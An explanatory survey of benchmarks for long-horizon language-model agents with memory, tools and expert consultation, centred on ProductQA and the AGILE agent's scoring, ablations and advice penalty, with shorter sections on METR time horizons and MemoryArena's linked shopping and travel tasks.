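# Benchmarks for long-horizon language model agents with memory, tools and human consultation

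## What a long-horizon agent benchmark measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, so that researchers can compare AI systems. Many benchmarks for language models, the programs that write text in reply to text, consist of separate questions, and the model starts afresh on each one. A long-horizon agent benchmark is more like a job. The system works through many steps or sessions that depend on one another, and it may look things up, run software, keep notes, ask a person for help and revisit its mistakes.

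A long-horizon agent benchmark tests an agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. This meaning had not yet settled in 2023 and 2024. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recounts that some researchers then applied the term to any model that could call a calculator, while others reserved it for systems with planning, tools, memory and reflection.

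### One shop, a hundred questions

Suppose a shop that sells forty kinds of headphones puts an agent on its customer desk, and a hundred customers send one question each. The first asks which over-ear pair under $100 lasts longest on a charge. The agent's language model doesn't have the catalogue, so it writes a database query. The query is a tool call, an action that runs external software, like a web search or a shell command. The model only produces text, so a separate program, the harness, runs the query and adds the resulting rows to the model's input for its next turn.

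The rows list battery life in minutes for two brands and in hours for the rest, and the agent needs three more queries to work this out. The instructions, question, queries and rows so far make up its context, the text that the model receives each time it chooses an action. A context has a maximum size, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the customer has an answer, the harness clears the context, which ends the session. A session is one stretch of work with its own context, in this case the work on one question.

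The second customer also asks about battery life. An agent that saved nothing runs the same four queries and may make the same mistake with the minutes. An agent with persistent memory, meaning information it saves in one session and can read in later ones, opens its note about the units and needs only one query. Later, a customer asks whether the folding model fits a travel case that the shop stopped selling last year. The catalogue has no entry for the case, so the agent can guess or consult a colleague in the stockroom. If it consults the colleague and saves the answer, it can help the next customer with that case without asking again. ProductQA, a 2024 dataset, puts an agent in a similar position.

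*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes the same problem in an office, where a debugging assistant without memory relearns the directory layout every Monday and then retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. Du also warns that one bad entry can contaminate a memory for many steps. If the shop's agent writes down the wrong travel case, it will give every later customer the same wrong answer, faster than before. A benchmark that only checked whether the agent keeps and reads notes would miss this error.

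### Why separate tasks cannot test memory

Suppose each of the hundred questions went to a fresh agent, together with the right catalogue pages. The scores would reflect reading and reasoning but not memory, because everything the agent needed would be in the prompt or turn up during the session.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryArena*, a benchmark of linked sessions, put this formally. In a single session on a task $s$, the agent picks its action $a_t$ with all earlier observations $o$ and actions $a$ in view:

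$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s,\; o_{1:t-1},\; a_{1:t-1})$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, the rule that turns what it sees into a choice. When a task consists of several sessions $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the record of the first has gone by the time the second begins. The agent then depends on a memory $M$, from which it retrieves something, $m_{i,t}$, at each step $t$ of session $i$. With $H_{i,t}$ for everything it has seen and done so far in that session:

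$$m_{i,t} = \text{Retrieve}(M, s_i, H_{i,t}), \qquad a_{i,t} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_i, H_{i,t}, m_{i,t})$$

After each session the harness updates $M$ with what happened. If $M$ starts empty and there is only one session, $m$ can contain only information already in the history, so a system with no memory could score just as well. $M$ can be as simple as the full transcript of earlier sessions pasted back into the prompt, an option He and colleagues test alongside more elaborate ones.

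Clearing the context between tasks is not enough to test learning, because remembering one task doesn't help with an unrelated one. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore rule out building a test of learning by chaining items from existing benchmarks. Those items are diverse and independent by design, so a strong enough model can do well on all of them without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues require tasks that share some hidden structure which the agent can discover only by working on them (the shop's mixed-up battery units would be an example). Early tasks have to reveal that structure, and initial scores have to leave room for improvement.

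*No Reset* (2026) does chain standard tasks, up to 20 or 40 in a row, but for a different purpose. It tests whether context left over from earlier work helps or hurts an agent on tasks it could do in isolation. A suite built to reward memory can't be used to test this, because its designers have made sure that remembering helps. The two positions seem compatible. A fall in score along a chain of ordinary tasks is decent evidence that old context interferes. A rise is harder to interpret, because nobody has first established that the tasks share anything an agent could learn.

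These papers use different terms. In *No Reset*, a "session" is the whole chain of tasks, whereas Asawa and colleagues call the chain a "task" and each problem in it an "instance".

### Acting and remembering, first apart and then together

Early agent benchmarks tested an agent's ability to act. According to *WorldLines* (2026), ALFWorld (2021) gives the agent household tasks in ordinary language. WebShop (2022) simulates an online store, and Mind2Web (2023) tests whether an agent can navigate websites. Each task stands alone and fits in one session. *Momento* (2026) criticises many newer benchmarks for web navigation, computer use and software engineering for also using standalone, single-session tasks.

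Memory research meanwhile tested recall. LoCoMo (2024) provides very long conversations spread over many sessions, and scores answers to questions about them and summaries of events. LongMemEval (2025) has 500 questions on chat histories of about 115,000 tokens. Some require the system to find a fact, others to combine information from several sessions, reason about dates, notice that a fact has changed, or decline to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. The system being tested took no part in these conversations and uses what it remembers only to answer. According to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), LongMemEval-V2 also scores answers to questions, although its histories are records of agents working on the web.

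*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) distinguishes tests of an agent's answers from tests of its actions. Suppose a customer mentions in passing that they have moved house. A LongMemEval-style question would be which address is current, while an action test would check where the agent sent the parcel. An agent could pass the first and fail the second if it can recall the new address when prompted but doesn't look for it while filling in the order form. *When Does Memory Help?* also sets aside long-context tests such as RULER and BABILong, in which a model reads one very long text in a single pass and so doesn't have to write information down and find it again.

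The two lines of work merged around 2026. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) traces the change from questions about a fixed history to tasks in which agents use memory to decide what to do, and names MemoryArena and VitaBench 2.0 as examples. The merger also had a practical reason. He et al. report that agents with near-maximum scores on LoCoMo did poorly when they had to act on what they remembered.

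### Four ways to count length

"Long-horizon" can refer to steps, tokens, sessions or human working time, and a benchmark can be long by one count and short by another.

A step is one action by the agent. He et al. report an average of 7.3 steps per task for WebShop, 13.3 for the web benchmark WebArena, 57 for MemoryArena and 214 for VeriGUI, which tests agents on graphical interfaces. These averages are hard to compare across environments because one step may be a mouse click and another may run a whole program.

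Token count measures how much text accumulates in a run, and so how close the run comes to the context limit, but it is a poor guide to difficulty. MemoryArena's web-search tasks average about 122,000 tokens. Its physics tasks average about 14,000, even though experts built them from chains of results in research papers.

The number of sessions measures how often an agent loses its context and has to rely on memory. MemoryArena's tasks have between 2 and 16 sessions, while the headphone shop has a hundred, most of them very short.

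Human working time is the odd one out, because it describes the task and not the agent's run. The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, the subject of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In its usual form the curve is

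$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is $h$, the length at which the agent should succeed half the time.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often mistaken for the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

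*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure when Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase every year.

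METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double seems more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. METR may also have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. This possible bias remains untested and could change the doubling time too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although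 both are tenfold.

The larger limitation for a study of memory is that METR deliberately makes its tasks self-contained, so neither the person nor the agent needs prior knowledge of the project. METR also counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The headphone shop's run would therefore count as a task of a few minutes repeated a hundred times, even though the hundredth answer may depend on a note from the first. A model's 27-hour horizon thus gives little idea of how well it would do at the shop's desk by the end of the week.

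### The parts of a benchmark

Benchmarks of this kind get their tasks in different ways. Asawa et al. wrote theirs from scratch and had two or three experts in each field review them. He et al. extended existing material, including WebShop's catalogue. *No Reset* keeps standard tasks unchanged, so that the same task can run alone or in a chain.

The tasks take place in an environment, which is everything the agent's actions can query or change, and a scorer judges the outcome. *AstronOS* (2026) lists some common pairings of environment and scorer. In SWE-bench, the environment is a software repository and the scorer is a set of tests that the repaired code must pass. In τ-bench, the agent serves a customer under company rules, and the scorer checks the final state of a database. Automatic scoring is easy to run and repeat, but it can overstate agents' ability. METR found that agents' results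 drop substantially when the scoring covers the work as a whole.

What a benchmark score means can depend on the memory rules, which set what the agent keeps after a session ends and whether it starts with an empty memory. In MemoryArena, memory starts empty on every task, so the agent remembers only what it learned during that task. *Continual Learning Exam* lets each harness choose what to keep, so its score reflects both the model and the harness.

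A benchmark that lets the agent consult someone can store the answers in advance, employ real people to give them, or use a simulated user, which is a program (usually another language model) that plays the person. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, uses a simulated user.

Finally, designers need to separate the tasks used to develop an agent from the held-out tasks used to score it. METR uses a small development set to choose a harness and fix spurious failures, then measures performance on a larger test set. The shop's owner might adjust the agent using questions about headphones and score it on questions about kettles.

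Researchers can try to find out where a score comes from by ablation, for example, which means rerunning the test with one component removed. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) compares the same agent with and without a separate memory component on 85 command-line tasks, after dropping four of the original 89 because of software failures unrelated to the agent. This kind of comparison isolates the component's effect only if nothing else changes. *AstronOS* compares five ways of carrying earlier decisions into a fresh session, with the same model and tools. The five differ both in what the model sees and in which steps run, so each result reflects the whole strategy.

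The other method, which Asawa and colleagues use, is the paired run. The same system does the same tasks twice, once keeping its saved experience (stateful) and once with that experience wiped before each task (stateless). The gain is the stateful score minus the stateless score. A shop assistant that gets 90 of the hundred questions right may have learned a great deal on the job, or it may have been able to answer those 90 from the start. The owner can find out which from the stateless score.

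## ProductQA: memory, tools, expert advice and reflection in one test

Feng, He and colleagues (2024), in *AGILE*, built an agent whose job is close to that of the headphone shop's customer desk. They trained and tested the agent, also called AGILE, on a dataset called ProductQA. It answers questions about Amazon products one at a time. It can query a product database, read notes from earlier sessions and ask an expert for a fixed penalty. After the expert replies, it can also reflect by writing down a general lesson for later. Earlier question-answering benchmarks each covered only some of these abilities.

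### The products and the questions

ProductQA has 88,229 question-answer pairs in 26 product groups of 17 to 20 products each. Twenty groups, such as headphones and coffee machines, are for training, and six are for testing: leggings, camera cases, motherboards, pans, rollerball pens and rifle scopes. The test products are therefore new to the agent, though how much this proves depends on how much the groups have in common.

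Each test group has between 1,995 and 2,671 questions, with one session per question. This makes ProductQA very long in sessions, but each session takes only a few steps. Each test product has about 120 questions, so a saved answer has many chances to be reused.

The products come from a public collection of Amazon reviews. Feng and colleagues kept products with at least 100 reviews and picked groups with varied technical details. In each group, they dropped the 10% of products with the most reviews, because these were probably in language models' training data, and randomly chose up to 20 of the rest. GPT-4 extracted product features from the reviews. Human annotators checked the features and compiled a table for each group, with up to 15 columns such as price and brand.

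Fact questions are about a detail of one product, such as the size of the driver in a pair of JVC headphones. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers from each batch of 30 reviews.

In search questions, a customer asks for a product that fits their wishes. To create these questions, a program first generated random database queries. GPT-4 then turned each query into a customer's request, and running the query gave the answer.

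Reasoning questions, such as whether wireless headphones are good enough for editing music, need general knowledge as well as product details. GPT-4 generated this knowledge, for example that ATX motherboards suit gaming because they have room for graphics cards. Annotators corrected it and wrote questions based on it.

Twenty annotators revised the questions and answers of all types. The researchers checked 5% of every batch and had the whole batch redone if less than 98% of the sample was correct. They describe the benchmark as based on real Amazon users' queries, but they also report that GPT-4 drafted the questions and that customers contributed only the reviews.

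| Question type | Training groups | Test groups |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | 49,503 (67%) | 5,852 (41%) |
| Search | 13,295 (18%) | 4,406 (31%) |
| Reasoning | 11,066 (15%) | 4,107 (29%) |

The test groups have a much larger share of search questions than the training groups, so the database matters more in the test.

Every question has a long answer, which is a paragraph in the style of customer service, and a short one, which is "yes", "no", a name or a value. The agent has to produce both. A program marks the short answer right only if it matches the key exactly, and this mark also supplies the reward in training. GPT-4 marks the long answer. When one of the researchers marked 100 long answers by hand, GPT-4's marks matched on 94%.

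Exact matching is easy to run and repeat, but a blind guess at a yes-or-no question is right about half the time. If three motherboards meet the customer's wishes on a search question, presumably only the one in the answer key is marked correct.

### One session, function by function

The language model operates the harness (the "executor" in *AGILE*) by writing function names. Feng and colleagues give an example, session 313 from the camera-case group, that uses most of the functions.

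1. GetQuestion fetches the customer's question, which is whether a certain camera case suits long trips and heavy loads. The harness adds the product's details, including its backpack straps, and the column names of the camera-case table.
2. RetrieveMemory looks for saved entries whose wording is close in meaning to the question. It adds at most one earlier question and answer about the same product, and one piece of general knowledge from any product. In session 313 the closest piece of knowledge is that cases without a tripod mount are bad for long exposures, which doesn't help.
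3. SearchProduct is for shopping requests, so session 313 skips it. When another customer wants an ASRock motherboard that supports at least 32 GB of memory, the model writes a database query with those two conditions. The harness runs it and adds the result, or the error message if the query fails.
4. The model now either answers by itself, with PredictAnswer, or calls SeekAdvice. In session 313 it calls SeekAdvice, and the expert replies that the straps spread the weight and make the case comfortable on long trips.
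5. Reflection gives the model a turn to write a lesson. It writes that camera cases with backpack straps spread the weight across the user's back and so reduce strain.
6. UpdateMemory saves the expert's answer and the lesson.
7. SubmitAnswer sends the customer the answer.
8. ClearContext ends the session.

The model doesn't change during the test, so only the memory carries over to session 314. The agent used the lesson about backpack straps again in sessions 721, 1265 and 1364 to answer questions about three other camera cases without asking for expert advice.

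To protect sellers' data, the harness lets the agent see an old question and answer only if they concern the same product, but general knowledge can come from anywhere in the run. This makes reflection important, because the expert's reply about one camera case can help with another only if the agent has first turned it into a general lesson.

In this workflow the agent also writes to memory only after it has asked the expert. It never finds out whether its own answers were right, so it can learn only by asking, and an agent that never asks ends the run with its memory still empty. This gives some protection against the contamination that Du describes, because the agent's own wrong answers stay out of memory. A bad lesson can still get in, though, since the note from session 313 would mislead the agent about a cheap case whose straps dug into the shoulders.

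### Training the agent

The main AGILE agent uses Vicuna-13b, an open model with 13 billion parameters. Feng and colleagues trained it in two stages. They used only 6 of the 20 training groups, chosen at random, because they had limited computing resources.

In the first stage the model imitated 55,772 example sessions. Even the six largest training groups have only 30,688 questions between them, so many questions must appear more than once, with different contents in memory. The memory held the most relevant earlier entry, a random one or nothing, which should teach the model to cope with useless notes. In the examples, the agent always queried the database for search questions. It answered other questions if the relevant knowledge was in memory or, failing that, if GPT-4 judged the context sufficient. Otherwise it asked an expert, so the model initially learned when to ask from GPT-4's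 judgments.

The second stage was reinforcement learning. The agent produced its own sessions, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the model to make well-rewarded choices more likely. Training on a whole run at once is impractical because it can contain millions of tokens, so the researchers treated sessions as separate and added a bonus for the future value of asking:

$$B_i = \beta\,\frac{\mathbb{1}[N_i > 0]}{M_i + 1}, \qquad \beta = 0.1$$

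$N_i$ is the number of similar questions still to come, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[N_i>0]$ is 1 if there are any and 0 if not. $M_i$ is the number of similar questions already in memory. The first time a recurring kind of question comes up, asking earns a bonus of 0.1. The second time, it earns 0.05, because the memory already holds a similar question. If no similar questions are still to come, there is no bonus. The bonus is a rule of thumb for training and isn't part of the test score.

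### The price of asking

A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer earns 0. Asking an expert for advice subtracts $c$, so a correct answer after advice earns $1-c$. In most of the ProductQA experiments $c$ is 0.3, so ten consultations lower the total score as much as three wrong answers.

Let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer in session $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $a_i$ be 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't. The reward is $y_i - c\,a_i$, and the total score is the average over all $n$ sessions:

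$$\text{total score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - c\,a_i) = \text{accuracy} - c \times \text{advice rate}$$

Feng and colleagues report a score of 0.784 for the main agent, which is its accuracy (0.854) minus 0.3 times its advice rate (0.233).

Under this formula, the agent should ask when $p < 1-c$, where $p$ is its probability of being right unaided, because answering scores $p$ on average and asking scores $1-c$. At $c=0.3$, it should ask whenever $p$ is below 70%. The training bonus raises this threshold to 80% for the first question of a recurring kind. To follow the rule, the agent has to estimate $p$ well, which is hard to teach with labelled examples because $p$ depends on the particular model's knowledge.

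A penalty for asking is one way to score an agent's questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) uses another, Ask-F1, which reflects both the precision and the recall of the questions.

### The scores of 2024

All the models in these results are old. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023, so the scores reflect what agents could do then. "Prompted" means the model received instructions but no training on ProductQA. The GPT-4 agent's instructions included the penalty for asking. The scores are averages over the six test groups at $c=0.3$.

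| System | Advice rate | Accuracy, short answers | Accuracy, long answers | Total score, short | Total score, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | – | 0.202 | 0.322 | – | – |
| GPT-4 alone | – | 0.464 | 0.571 | – | – |
| Vicuna-13b in AGILE, prompted | 0.174 | 0.174 | 0.294 | 0.122 | 0.242 |
| GPT-3.5 in AGILE, prompted | 0.323 | 0.508 | 0.644 | 0.411 | 0.547 |
| GPT-4 in AGILE, prompted | 0.208 | 0.780 | 0.809 | 0.718 | 0.747 |
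| Vicuna-7b in AGILE, trained | 0.179 | 0.818 | 0.800 | 0.764 | 0.746 |
| Vicuna-13b in AGILE, trained | 0.233 | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.784 | 0.784 |

The trained 13B agent, a small open model, scored 0.784, against 0.718 for GPT-4 in the same framework. However, the agent had been trained on thousands of ProductQA questions and GPT-4 had not. Some of the gap is probably due to the form of the answers, since the agent led by 7.4 points on short answers, which had to match the key exactly, and by 4.5 points on long ones. The 7B agent beat GPT-4 on short answers and was level with it on long ones.

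Feng and colleagues don't include an agent that asks the expert every time, which would be a useful comparison. It would get everything right and lose $c$ in every session, for a score of $1-c$, or 0.700 at $c = 0.3$. The GPT-4 agent's score of 0.718 is only slightly higher.

The accuracy figures also include the answers that came from the expert, so the agent's accuracy on the questions it answered alone was lower. If every advised answer counts as right, that accuracy is

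$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{advice rate}}{1 - \text{advice rate}}$$

This gives 0.81 for the trained 13B agent and 0.72 for the GPT-4 agent. The assumption looks safe because untrained Vicuna's short-answer accuracy and advice rate were both 0.174, as we would expect if it got every advised answer right and every other answer wrong.

### What each component contributed

Feng and colleagues ran a series of ablations. The last column below is calculated with the formula above.

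| Agent | Advice rate | Accuracy | Total score | Change in score | Accuracy when answering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 0.233 | 0.854 | 0.784 | – | 0.810 |
| No reflection | 0.270 | 0.852 | 0.771 | −0.013 | 0.797 |
| No reinforcement learning | 0.256 | 0.843 | 0.766 | −0.018 | 0.789 |
| No memory | 0.407 | 0.876 | 0.754 | −0.030 | 0.791 |
| No advice | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.747 | −0.037 | 0.747 |
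| All advice at the start | 0.233 | 0.812 | 0.742 | −0.042 | 0.755 |
| No tools | 0.492 | 0.864 | 0.717 | −0.067 | 0.732 |

Tools made the largest difference. Without the database, the share of sessions in which the agent asked the expert rose by 25.9 percentage points. Search questions make up about 31% of the test, so the agent probably passed most of them to the expert.

The agent without memory was more accurate than the full agent (0.876 against 0.854) because it asked for expert advice far more often, in 40.7% of sessions instead of 23.3%. If ProductQA reported only accuracy, memory would look slightly harmful.

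Reflection made the smallest difference, 1.3 points. Three repeats of the full agent's reinforcement learning gave total scores of 0.784, 0.787 and 0.788, so the effect is probably larger than the noise from training. But the repeats covered only the full agent, so the noise in the ablations is unknown.

Removing advice lowers accuracy by 10.7 points and score by 3.7 points. Since the agent saves notes only after asking, this ablation also leaves the memory empty. The drops therefore show the combined value of asking and remembering the replies.

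The agent in the row "all advice at the start" asked as often as the full agent but used up its consultations in the first sessions, whatever the question. It did worse than the agent that never asked, probably because it used many consultations on easy questions and had none left for the hard ones that came later.

This agent also provides a rough test of how much the saved notes help. It had received an average of more than 500 expert answers per product group by the time its consultations ran out. It then got 75.5% of its own answers right, against 74.7% for the agent that never asked and had nothing in memory. On these figures, hundreds of saved answers raised accuracy by less than one point, and the full agent's 81% seems to come more from choosing the right questions to ask the expert about than from what it remembered.

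That is hard to reconcile with the result for the agent without memory, which needed so much more help. Perhaps notes on hard questions are much more useful than notes on whatever came first. The agent's training could also explain it. The training examples showed the agent answering when relevant knowledge was in memory and often asking when it wasn't, so an agent with an empty memory might ask too often, even when it knows the answer. Feng and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the agent without memory. If they only switched the memory off, the result shows how much the trained agent depended on it, and an agent trained without memory might have done better.

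Reinforcement learning raised the main agent's score by 1.8 points. It helped much more in an extra experiment, where the training examples contained consultations placed at random in a quarter of cases. After imitating these examples, the agent asked for advice in only 1.4% of sessions and scored 0.745. Reinforcement learning then raised its advice rate to 30.6% and its score to 0.798, which is higher than the main agent's. The researchers suspect that the random start let the agent explore more widely, whereas the main agent began with GPT-4's judgement of when to ask.

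The full agent also asked for advice steadily less often as the run went on. The researchers plot the advice rate over the 200 sessions following successive points in the run (apparently a moving window, since the runs go past session 1,300). Agents without reflection or without reinforcement learning asked considerably more. We would expect the full agent's decline if saved answers gradually replaced the expert. A matching curve for the agent without memory would strengthen the case, because that curve should stay flat.

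### How the price changes the ranking

The ranking of these agents depends on $c$, which the benchmark's designers choose. With the reported advice rates and accuracies held fixed, the formula gives each agent's score at other prices. The full agent and the agent without memory draw level when

$$0.854 - 0.233c = 0.876 - 0.407c, \qquad c = \frac{0.022}{0.174} \approx 0.13$$

Below that price the agent without memory wins, because it asks more and asking is cheap. The agent that never asks always scores 0.747, and it draws level with the full agent when

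$$0.854 - 0.233c = 0.747, \qquad c = \frac{0.107}{0.233} \approx 0.46$$

This break-even point is the number of correct answers gained per consultation. Per hundred questions, the full agent consulted the expert 23.3 times and got 10.7 more answers right than the agent that never asked. Each consultation therefore added an average of 0.46 correct answers, so consulting was worthwhile only if each consultation was penalized by less than that.

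| Agent, with rates fixed | $c=0.1$ | $c=0.3$ | $c=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 0.831 | 0.784 | 0.738 |
| No memory | 0.835 | 0.754 | 0.673 |
| Never asks | 0.747 | 0.747 | 0.747 |
| Always asks | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.500 |

The agent that always asks for advice scores higher than the full agent when the penalty for asking is below about 0.19. So where the agent without memory overtakes the full agent, always asking would beat both. At such low penalties, ProductQA mostly rewards an agent for recognising that it loses little by asking.

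The table recalculates scores for agents trained with a penalty of $c=0.3$ per request for advice. Agents trained with other penalties behave differently. Feng and colleagues found that the full agent almost stopped asking at $c=0.5$. An agent that rarely asks loses little to the penalty, so retraining probably shrinks or removes the reversal at that level. At $c=0.1$, an agent with the random start asked in 67.1% of sessions, got 98.1% of answers right and scored 0.914, well above the table's 0.831 but only slightly above the 0.900 for always asking. ProductQA seems to distinguish agents best at moderate penalties, where always asking and never asking are both poor strategies.

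### A medical exam with a full memory

Feng and colleagues also tested AGILE on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical school entrance exams. The agent used Meerkat-7b, a small medical model, and the penalty for asking for advice was 0.4. Its memory initially held every question and answer from the training set, along with a lesson GPT-4 had written for each. In each session, the agent retrieved the five closest questions and lessons.

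| Agent on MedMCQA | Advice rate | Accuracy | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 in AGILE, prompted | 0.194 | 0.697 | 0.619 |
| GPT-4 in AGILE, prompted | 0.421 | 0.884 | 0.716 |
| Meerkat-7b in AGILE, trained | 0.316 | 0.852 | 0.726 |
| No reinforcement learning | 0.322 | 0.837 | 0.708 |
| No reflection | 0.368 | 0.790 | 0.643 |
| No advice | 0.000 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| No memory | 0.506 | 0.741 | 0.539 |

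The GPT-4 agent's score here is calculated from the formula. The paper reports 0.721, which doesn't match the accuracy and advice rate it gives for that agent, though the trained agent leads either way. A similar mismatch matters more on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The paper reports 0.567 for GPT-4 there, but the formula gives 0.606. If the accuracy and advice rate are correct, the trained agent's lead shrinks from 10.8% to under 4%.

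The paper compares the trained agent's 85.2% accuracy on MedMCQA with 79.1% for MedPrompt, an elaborate GPT-4 prompting method that was then the best published. But the agent was given the correct answer on 31.6% of the questions, while MedPrompt got no help. Without advice, the agent got 62.0% right. The comparison with the GPT-4 agent is fairer because both agents could ask for advice and faced the same penalty for doing so.

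Reflection made a difference of 8.3 points here, compared with 1.3 on ProductQA. One possible reason is that GPT-4 wrote the initial lessons in memory. If removing reflection also removed those lessons, the ablation partly measures the value of a stronger model's notes as well as the agent's ability to learn from its own experience.

Removing memory lowered the score by 18.7 points and left the agent worse off than if it had never asked the expert or had always asked. It was right on about 48% of the questions it chose to answer alone, while the original Meerkat-7b, without any framework, got 53.4% on the whole exam. An agent that hands half of its questions to an expert should do better on the rest, since it can keep the easy ones. The agent seems to have come to rely on retrieved examples during training and to have done badly without them, so the 18.7-point drop probably overstates what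 memory added.

### An expert who is never wrong

When the agent calls SeekAdvice in ProductQA, the harness plays the expert by returning the long answer that the dataset lists as correct. This simulated expert never misreads a question and takes no longer over hard questions than easy ones. If the dataset's answer is wrong, the expert repeats the mistake and the scorer marks it as correct. Human experts would sometimes give answers that differ from the key. Because ProductQA's expert never does, the benchmark can't show whether an agent knows when to doubt advice or would notice that two pieces of advice conflict.

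This also affects the penalty for asking, $c$, which has to account only for the expert's time when the expert is perfect. If the expert is right with probability $r$, asking would earn $r - c$ on average, so at $r = 0.9$ and $c = 0.3$ the agent should ask only when it is less than 60% sure. An agent that learned the 70% threshold from a perfect expert would ask too often.

The later *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (2026) also penalizes agents for consulting an expert, by between 0.1 and 0.5, but its expert is usually another language model, GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, which can make mistakes. The researchers tune that penalty to balance accuracy and cost. In ProductQA, the penalty is part of the scoring rule, so two agents' total scores are comparable only if both used the same penalty.

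There appear to be no published ProductQA results for any 2025 or 2026 model. Feng and colleagues' public code repository includes the test script but lists no newer scores. *Shopping Companion* (2026) tests shopping agents with memory and tools on a catalogue of 1.29 million products, compared with ProductQA's 517. Its agents search a customer's past conversations for preferences such as disliked brands, but none of their four tools lets them consult an expert. Current models would very likely beat the 2024 accuracy figures, though some may have trained on the questions, which have been public since then. It is harder to guess whether they would also be better at deciding when to ask an expert.

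## Testing whether agents act on what they remember

In ProductQA, an agent uses its notes to answer customers' questions. But agents often need a fact that nobody has asked about. Suppose a customer bought a compact soundbar last week and now orders a wall mount for the television. Unlike in a recall test, nobody mentions the soundbar, so the agent has to remember it unprompted and work out that it rules out a low-profile mount.

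The agent can get this wrong in three ways. The failure is "not stored" if the harness saved a note about the soundbar but left out its size. It is "not retrieved" if the size is in memory but doesn't reach the agent's context when the agent needs it. It is "retrieved but not used" if the agent has the size in its context but still buys the low-profile mount. *WorldMemArena* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides a memory's life into similar stages: write, maintain, retrieve and use. Maintenance matters if the customer exchanges the soundbar for a larger one, because keeping the outdated note is then worse than having no note.

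A model may not use a fact even when it is in context. In PrefEval, a user states a preference and, after ten turns about other things, makes a request whose answer should reflect it. In *Leto*, Chen and Paracha (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, the whole conversation, and its answers followed the preference only 3.3% of the time. The rate rose to 60.5% with their memory system, Leto, which puts a short profile of the user into the context before each conversation.

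### How MemoryArena links its sessions

MemoryArena has 701 tasks with an average of 6.9 linked subtasks, and each subtask is a session. Memory is empty when a task begins, and the harness runs Retrieve at the start of each session and Update at the end. Systems implement these two operations differently. With full history, Update appends the transcript and Retrieve returns everything. A retrieval system cuts transcripts into pieces and returns those that best match the new instructions. Memory systems such as Mem0 and Letta rewrite the transcripts as notes or facts.

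The formal description allows a memory lookup at every step, but He and colleagues retrieve once per session to save money. An agent that discovers mid-session what it needs to know presumably can't search its memory again.

| Environment | Tasks | Sessions per task | Why later sessions depend on earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 150 | 6 | Each product must be compatible with earlier purchases |
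| Group travel | 270 | 5–9 | New travellers refer to other travellers' plans |
| Web search | 221 | 2–16 | Each session adds a condition to the same search |
| Maths | 40 | 2–16 | Each question builds on earlier results |
| Physics | 20 | 2–12 | Each question builds on earlier results |

Each travel task starts with a finished itinerary for one person, and five to eight others then join one at a time. A newcomer may ask to share a dinner with someone, or may state a preference relative to another traveler's plans. In one task, Jasmine wants a breakfast that costs within 10% of Rebecca's lunch on the third day and has a higher rating. Rebecca's lunch cost $48 and was rated 2.9, so the agent has to find a restaurant that costs between $43.20 and $52.80 and is rated above 2.9. These references can form chains of up to four links.

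For the search tasks, He and colleagues took hard questions from an existing benchmark, dropped those that an agent could answer in a single interaction, and split each remaining question into a series of conditions. The maths and physics tasks follow the order of a derivation in a research paper, from the early lemmas to the main claim. Each took a senior PhD-level expert 8 to 10 hours to prepare.

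### A bundle of six purchases

The soundbar comes from one of MemoryArena's shopping tasks. The agent shops for a television in the first session, a compact Sony soundbar in the second and a wall mount in the third. The instructions include the compatibility rules, one of which is that compact soundbars go with articulating mounts (which have a movable arm) but not with low-profile ones. They don't repeat which soundbar the agent bought.

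The agent chooses from five mounts, three of which are compatible. It also has to apply a preference, such as the highest rating or the lowest price, so only one of the three is correct. All six purchases together must stay within a budget.

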